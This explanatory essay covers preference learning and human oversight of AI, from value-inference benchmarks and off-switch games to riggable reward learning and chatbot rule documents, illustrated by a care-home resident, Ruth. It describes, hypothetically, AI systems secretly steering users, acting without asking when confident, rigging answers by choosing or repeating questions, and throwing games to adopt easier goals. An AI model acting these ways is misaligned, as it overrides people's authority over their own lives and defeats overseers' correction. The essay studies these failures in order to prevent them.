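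*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the setting in which a model works changes the preferences and values it expresses far more than rewording a question or reordering the options does. It describes a model's preferences as a family of stances that vary with context. Some variation is reasonable, since a tutor and a nurse should weigh comfort differently. But a model's answer to a test question about what makes a life go well may not predict what it will favour when running a care home.

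### Learning a user's values from their choices

A system that serves a particular person has to learn from that person's behaviour, even if it has read a lot about people in general. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient values will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned to match the specialty will recommend family doctors, even those who explain things poorly.

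Their test is built like HappyFaces, with values and styles in place of faces and words. Each test item shows the model 5, 20 or 40 past choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The user always prefers the tool that combines a certain moral value with a certain superficial feature. For example, the preferred tool puts avoiding harm first and adapts to the user, while the rejected tool puts correcting past errors first and always works the same way. The model then predicts the user's choice between two new tools with the features swapped, so that the tool that puts avoiding harm first always works the same way and the tool that puts correcting past errors first adapts to the user. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

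Ashkinaze and colleagues used eleven values, including justice, honouring commitments and tradition, and twenty superficial features. They set the choices in eight fields, such as health care, law and education. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers, of which only 30 percent followed the value, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 40 percent and the worst, GPT-4.1 mini, 23 percent. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Tradition was the only value the models followed about half the time.

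Arguably, there was no right answer. The past choices fit a user who cares about avoiding harm and a user who likes adaptable software equally well, and the second explanation may even be the more natural one when choosing software. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and that a perfect coincidence between values and style is a worst case. They found that people could recognise the values in the descriptions, and that people who knew which value a user preferred predicted the choice 91 percent of the time. But these checks did not require people to work out the value from examples, so they do not show whether people would have done better than the models.

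The follow-up experiments weaken this defence. When the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value, the score rose only to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because they focused on superficial features. Yet the models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied. They seem to have understood the values but failed to infer them from the user's choices.

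All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the scores may be out of date. The test also measures how well a model predicts somebody else's choices, which isn't direct evidence of what the model itself would pursue. But a care home's system could easily make the kind of mistake being tested for. After a month of records showing that Ruth rings her sister at six, the system might infer that she likes a phone call before supper and arrange for a volunteer to ring her instead.

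### Wants and mistakes

Even a system that knew everything Ruth would ever do could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this with a simple model. A person has a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns their wants into behaviour and includes all their biases and blunders. Their policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then

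policy = p(R).

An observer sees what a person does, but not the reward function R that represents what they want, or the planner that turns R into actions. Any R can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore R and simply output what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching the person in more situations cannot help, since their model already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person does. Without some assumption about the planner, a system that acts on its best guess at R could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

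Scientists who have too many explanations for the same facts usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Here the simplest explanations include some absurd ones:

- Ruth wants nothing at all, and just happens to behave as she does.
- Ruth is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- Ruth is perfectly irrational, and everything she does is what she least wants to do.

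Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account also has to separate her wants from her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of their preferences has to specify how much of each offer for chocolate came from bias and how much from liking chocolate.

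There is a further difficulty even for someone who has found the sensible account. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of pursuing them behaves identically, and the description is hardly any longer. On one account Ruth wants to talk to her sister and sensibly picks up the phone. On the other she wants to avoid her sister and reliably does the wrong thing. A system that served the wants in the first account would protect the calls, and one that served the wants in the second would stop them.

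Looking inside a person's head may help us tell what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that both must show their cards. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that his hand is even better. She wants opposite things in the two cases but takes the same action. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, but we would already have to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

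### How much ordinary assumptions can do

The claim about simplicity is less secure than the claim that behaviour fits any set of wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is complicated, but they only conjecture that it is more complicated than the absurd ones. A critic can reply that the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and that the absurd accounts would then be slightly longer because they start from a description of that behaviour. The laws of physics are complicated too, and physicists still rely on simplicity to find them. This is a good objection, but a system would still have to tell Ruth's wants from their opposite by a very small difference in length, and which account is shorter can depend on the programming language.

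In practice, a system can start with more than observations of behaviour. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as proof that people share what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply, and they hope that a few of these will be enough. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how this might work. Designers label a few examples, such as a case of bias, and add a few general claims, such as that people are at least weakly rational. The system could then interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, and learn the rest from them.

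In Armstrong's pessimistic version, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few labels. For example, some moral feelings about purity reuse the emotion of disgust, and a bias can look like a taste. The system would do well on cases similar to the labelled examples and go wrong on less similar ones. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the categories themselves would be unclear. Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's essay that comparing what people do with what they approve of could reduce the number of assumptions needed, since many biases affect the two differently. If a resident drinks his whisky every night but approves of the staff locking it up, the two facts together are better evidence of what he wants than his drinking alone.

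Language models have made the optimistic version more plausible than it was in 2020. They were trained on the psychology papers, and they can usually recognise a well-known bias from a description. Ordinary assumptions are probably enough for everyday purposes, and no sensible designer would build a system that treated it as a serious possibility that Ruth hates everything she does.

They help much less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. One carer may see Ruth's calls as loyalty, while another may see them as a bad habit she cannot break. A model trained on everything both carers have read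 will have support for either view, so its designers, or Ruth, will have to decide which one it acts on.

Even if the system correctly learned what Ruth wants, she would not be safe from interference. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person is less than fully rational, a system that maximises the satisfaction of their real wants can do better by taking over their decisions. If Ruth really wants a better relationship with her sister but is going about it badly, the system could serve that want by steering her into calmer conversations without telling her. They admit in a footnote that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination.

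## How continuing human input can work, and how it can fail

A system that could secretly steer Ruth into calmer conversations could also ask her whether she wants help with them. Asking is the obvious approach when designers cannot work out in advance what people want. Co-production and planners who keep updating a proxy both rely on it. But the system must first recognise that it needs to ask, and it must have a reason to accept an answer that conflicts with its plans.

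### When clicks and smiles come apart

Armstrong's main example in *Reward splintering for AI design* is an AI system that deals with one person after another. After each interaction, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". In training, the system gets a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one.

The system builds its own list of features that help it predict what will happen. Suppose it starts to record whether people arrive in a good mood. This helps it predict clicks, because cheerful people click "happy" more often, but gives no evidence that the goal is anything other than happy clicks. Then it starts to record smiles. In its old data, smiles match the reward almost perfectly, so its designers might have wanted happy clicks, smiles or a mixture of the two. So far it makes no difference which they wanted,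 because whatever produces more of one also produces more of the other.

Later the system encounters people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. It should pursue everyone who leaves and try to get them to complete the form if the goal is clicks, but let them go if the goal is smiles. Armstrong considers a smile a much more reliable sign of happiness than a completed form, and most designers would probably agree, but the system cannot learn this from the training labels.

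Two goals can also conflict for the first time after training. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In its training examples it either made somebody happy or enforced the law, and it never had to choose between them. Further learning sometimes resolves such a conflict. The system might find that its programmers approve of both happy people and enforced laws, and infer that approval was the goal all along. But approval can also be a poor proxy for wellbeing, as with the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

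Armstrong wants extra caution about anything that was fixed during training but that the system can now change. A police AI learns to enforce existing laws, but a powerful one might be able to get them rewritten. Similarly, Ruth's wish to ring her sister is a fact about her in the home's old records, but the system could learn to influence that wish.

### Measuring the disagreement

To detect the problem, the system keeps a list of candidate reward functions that fit its training labels. Armstrong scores the fit of each candidate r as

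f(r) = exp(−d − c),

where d measures how far r departs from the labels and c measures how complicated r is. Suppose clicks match the labels exactly and smiles miss a few, so that d is 0 for clicks and 0.1 for smiles, and c is 1 for both. The scores are then 0.37 and 0.33, so the labels hardly favour either candidate.

The system then works out how well it could do by each candidate. Say it has three possible policies, with these results for every ten visitors:

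| Policy | Happy clicks | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue everyone for a click | 9 | 1 |
| Tell jokes and let people go | 1 | 9 |
| Solve the problem and mention the form once | 4 | 4 |

Armstrong measures divergence by taking the weighted average of the best scores possible on each candidate separately, then subtracting the best weighted average that a single policy can reach. With equal weights, the first term is ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. No single policy averages more than 5, so the divergence is 4. If clicks and smiles still went together, one policy could produce nine of each and the divergence would be zero. Once the divergence passes a set threshold, the system should stop acting as if it knew its goal.

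The measure can reveal disagreement only among the candidates on the list. If neither clicks nor smiles reflect whether visitors got good advice, the system could give bad advice without warning. The penalty for complexity is also a risk, because a sensible account of what people want may be more complicated than a crude one.

### Acting before the answer arrives

Until somebody settles the matter, the system has to do something. If it maximised the plain average of clicks and smiles, it would choose one of the two extreme policies, which average 5 against 4 for the moderate one. A more cautious method is to add logarithms:

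- extreme policies: log 9 + log 1 ≈ 2.20
- moderate policy: log 4 + log 4 ≈ 2.77

The moderate policy now wins, although it produces fewer clicks and smiles in total. Logarithms measure proportional gains, so going from one smile to two counts as much as going from four to eight. A policy with ten clicks and no smiles would score minus infinity, so the system would never let either candidate fall to zero.

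This protection depends on where the scales start. Adding 10 points to every score in the table would give each extreme policy log 19 + log 11 ≈ 5.34 and the moderate one log 14 + log 14 ≈ 5.28, so the system would again choose an extreme policy. Designers therefore have to decide what a score of zero means, which is a judgement about value.

Foolish candidates also get a share. A system that learned from videos of happy people might be unsure whether to make people happy or to make more such videos. With the sum of logarithms, it would make a great many videos but also make people happy, which is much better than making only videos.

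Armstrong would start with a deliberately overcautious method, such as a smooth minimum, which judges a policy mainly by the candidate on which it does worst. He expects the system to adopt a less blunt method as it learns more about human values. A reader of his essay suggests giving extra weight to bad features, so that a plan could be rejected for resembling something undesirable even if it resembles something desirable more closely.

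Mixing works badly when the compromise is worse than either alternative. If the home's system cannot tell whether Ruth wants calm evenings or contact with her sister, it might limit the calls to five minutes. The sisters might then start a quarrel and run out of time to make up.

The other response is to ask a human. Armstrong wants the system to choose the question that best separates candidates that fit the labels well but are hard to satisfy together. Asking whether it was a success when a visitor smiled but left without clicking could eliminate a candidate at once, whereas asking about a visitor who smiled and clicked would be useless.

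That question is easy to write when it is about clicks and smiles, but harder when the system's concepts are complicated and don't correspond to any human word. An image classifier can show somebody a picture, but a system that runs a care home may have no simple way to show its owners which two ideas of a good evening no longer match. It could use its own intelligence to explain, but then the owners would have to trust the explanation.

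### The argument from the off switch

Even a well-phrased question does little good if the system ignores the answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have developed a theory of assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind it:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
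- At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show why such a machine might let people switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

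Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, takes an example from Russell. An AI assistant could book its user into an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she likes the idea, and in that case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth

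0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Her refusal does no harm by the assistant's own standards, because she refuses only when the booking would have been bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

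A robot with a fixed goal has no such reason to wait. If it is certain that the booking is good, a refusal is just an obstacle, like a lightning strike on its power supply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead treats the refusal as evidence about its goal.

The result is useful, but it gives Ruth less protection than someone who puts preferences first would want. The robot defers because her answer is informative, and it would stop deferring if it were sure enough that it knew better. Anyone who thinks Ruth has authority over her own life would want the robot to accept her refusal even when the robot is certain she is making a mistake.

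### When the argument fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give one example of how human input can fail. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly certain about what it should do and the child has very little idea. Whether a robot should defer to a person depends on how uncertain the robot is and how good the person's decisions are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

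A system could easily make the mistake of putting the man with dementia in the same category as a toddler. It could make the same mistake with Ruth if it took her evening quarrels as evidence of poor judgement.

Neth shows how little human error it takes. Suppose the assistant is now more confident, and thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now let e be the chance that the user's answer is misleading, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she is fooling herself. Asking and obeying is then worth

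0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

If e is above about 1.2 percent, this is less than 40, and the assistant books without asking. For the less confident assistant in the first example, the same calculation gives 18 − 26e, so it would keep asking until nearly 31 percent of answers were misleading.

Neth accepts that not deferring can be rational from a confident assistant's point of view, but he worries that the assistant's initial beliefs might be strange. Assistance games were attractive because designers would not have to specify the right goal. If answers can mislead, though, designers have to specify the right initial beliefs about people's preferences, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth mentions Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, which a confident system might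 carry out without asking anyone.

Neth's other objection is that a system might not value learning. The proof assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A designer might instead prefer a system that gives special weight to the worst outcome, and such a system sometimes avoids information because it might be misleading. Current AI systems do not obviously follow any of these decision rules, as Neth acknowledges, so both the proof and his objections apply to them only indirectly.

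People and machines also know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows which version its program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

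| Her computer | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the best she can do is refuse when she has version 1 and agree when she has version 2, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs any program for version 1 without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about programs for version 2. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses her.

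Garber and colleagues prove that if either the user or the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But they also prove that limited communication or giving the user more information can make the best assistant defer less often. The home's owners therefore can't assume that telling residents a little more will always give residents more control.

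Asking also takes time and attention. Garber and colleagues cite work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the original result holds only if there is no penalty for getting human feedback. In the example with the confident assistant, asking gains only half a point, so a one-point penalty would be enough to stop the assistant from asking.

Some researchers are trying to build obedience in more directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the assistance game. The machine must neither block nor provoke use of its off switch, and must otherwise pursue its goals effectively. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another. A system with such utilities could rank Ruth's "no" above any gain in her happiness, which comes closer to recognising her authority.

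### Choosing the answer by choosing the question

All this assumes that asking people what they want doesn't change what they want. Neth notes that a proposal might change the user's preferences, and the system would then have reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A system can also exploit the way it asks without changing what anyone wants.

Suppose the home's system can ask Ruth one of two questions. It predicts that she would say yes to "Would you like more peaceful evenings?" and no to "Would you like to stop talking to your sister?" If a yes to the first question would count as permission to stop the calls, the system can determine its own instructions by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong describes this as getting humans to sign off on a reward function that the system has picked.

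In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a similar case mathematically. A child will adopt the goal of becoming a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, because that goal is easier to achieve, and being a doctor brings 1. The child can choose which parent to ask, but can ask only one.

If the parents are sure to agree, the child learns by asking them, because the child doesn't know the answer and can't affect it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, and will learn nothing because the child already knew what she would say.

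In a less obvious case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make either answer more likely. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggable. Yet when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career.

A chess example shows why that matters. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI's goal is to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal without changing sides. Either way, each goal has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does best by reversing the goal, because losing a chess match on purpose is much easier than winning one.

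Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with a riggable learning process may accept a guaranteed loss on every goal it is considering in order to steer its learning towards an easier goal. They also prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the two are equivalent on average if the range of possible environments is large enough. They propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the child's case, a simple solution is for someone else to decide beforehand which parent to ask.

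Armstrong's essay proposes a partial remedy for systems that choose their own questions. People would label past questions and answers as manipulative or not, and the system would favour questions similar to those labelled non-manipulative. It could also propose new questions and ask whether people consider them manipulative. He recognises that this is circular, because the system has to ask about manipulation without manipulating the people it asks.

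Armstrong thinks this works only up to a point. A capable enough system could get people to give any answer using only questions that pass as honest, and could influence how future questions are labelled in the same way. He argues that people then have nothing left to teach it, because it can already predict whatever they would teach or could have led them to teach the opposite. At that point, he would let the system finish defining its goal by its own judgement, with an extra layer of caution.

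This does not follow for every question, because a system that can predict an answer cannot always choose it. If Ruth would refuse to give up her sister however anyone put the question, the system may predict her refusal, but it cannot get a different answer by changing the wording. Her answer still matters because she is using her authority over her own life as well as supplying information.

Armstrong's difficulty arises when fair questions get different answers. The person may not have made up her mind, in which case the system should not substitute its judgement for hers. The owners could have somebody outside the home write the questions, phrase each one in opposite ways and tell Ruth if her answers conflict. Until she has had time to think, it is usually safest to leave the calls as they are. These steps would not stop a system that could also manipulate the outsider, so the questions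 need to be settled before the system becomes that capable.

### When people change their answers

People also give different answers when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the life years the patient stood to gain.

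Each session had 60 such choices, and participants could take part in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients in random order to make the choices harder to remember. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest of these, while the features were split evenly in the two hardest. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks. The results cover only this group.

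On average, they changed their answer to the same choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. People were also less consistent if they weighed more features and, to a modest extent, if they took longer to decide. This suggests that the changes were not all due to carelessness, since careless people would be unlikely to take longer.

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the choices. They grouped participants by how consistent their answers were and by how stable the way they seemed to decide was between sessions. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors in every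 group. Some error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict somebody who answers the same question differently each time. But for the most unstable people, the individual models also made more errors as time passed after training, in three of four tests.

The choices alone do not show why people changed. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. If they were tired, a system should follow their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Their participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so doctors might be steadier, and views might shift more over several years.

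Given these figures, Neth's limit of 1.2 percent looks very demanding. An inconsistent answer is not necessarily misleading, but if even a tenth of the changes were mistakes, a confident assistant could be close to the point where it stops asking. Repeating the question helps a little. If one answer in ten is a mistake and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 percent of the time.

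But a system that decides when to repeat a question can rig the result without changing the wording. Suppose that on any given evening there is a 90 percent chance that Ruth would refuse to give up the calls. If the system asked every evening and stopped at the first yes, it would have a 65 percent chance of getting her agreement within ten days. The owners should therefore fix the timing in advance and treat a second refusal as seriously as a first acceptance. The system can reasonably ask again after a fixed period, or when Ruth's circumstances change or she raises the matter herself. If her answer has changed, somebody should ask why before the system acts on it, especially if the action would be hard to undo.

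### What chatbot makers tell their models

Chatbots cannot stop to ask about everything, so their makers write general rules on how to treat users. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 reorganises the guidance around underlying values, to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

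Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits. Developers, the businesses that build products with its models, direct their applications within those limits. Users direct the model's work, subject to OpenAI's limits and the developer's direction.

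Two of the five values, supporting human agency and showing care, bear on wellbeing, which is not itself one of the five. To support human agency, a model should leave people better able to understand their situation and make their own decisions. To show care, it should consider the situation of anyone its work affects, respect the relevant norms and be reliable. The emphasis on agency fits the view that people should judge their own wellbeing. But the new version also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. This saves users from repeating themselves, though the model may rely on an old preference when it should have asked.

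Anthropic publishes a constitution for its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company intends Claude to behave, and it plays a crucial role in Claude's training. It is written mainly for Claude to read, and several Claude models contributed to it. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, stresses that the text explains the company's reasons as well as its intentions.

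The constitution gives the model a more explicit role in judging a user's wellbeing. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes the aim of supporting "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Claude therefore has to form some view of what flourishing means for that user and notice when a request conflicts with it. That could protect someone from flattery like GPT-4o's, but it could also make Claude paternalistic if it trusted its own view of flourishing more than the user's.

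In practice the two companies may differ less than this suggests. If someone asked at midnight for help with an angry resignation letter, a model following either approach could reasonably suggest waiting until morning, then write the letter if the user still wanted it. OpenAI also relies on its models' judgement, and both companies keep the power to write the rules. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and promises to be open about where Claude falls short.

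Such rules would be harder to apply in the care home. Its owners would be the developer, and they might tell the system to keep the evenings calm. Ruth might be a user who asks it to dial her sister's number, or only a person affected by its decisions. General values such as agency and care favour letting her make the call, but a model also needs a rule for how far the owners' instructions can limit her choice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the old Spec solid and considers the new one similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
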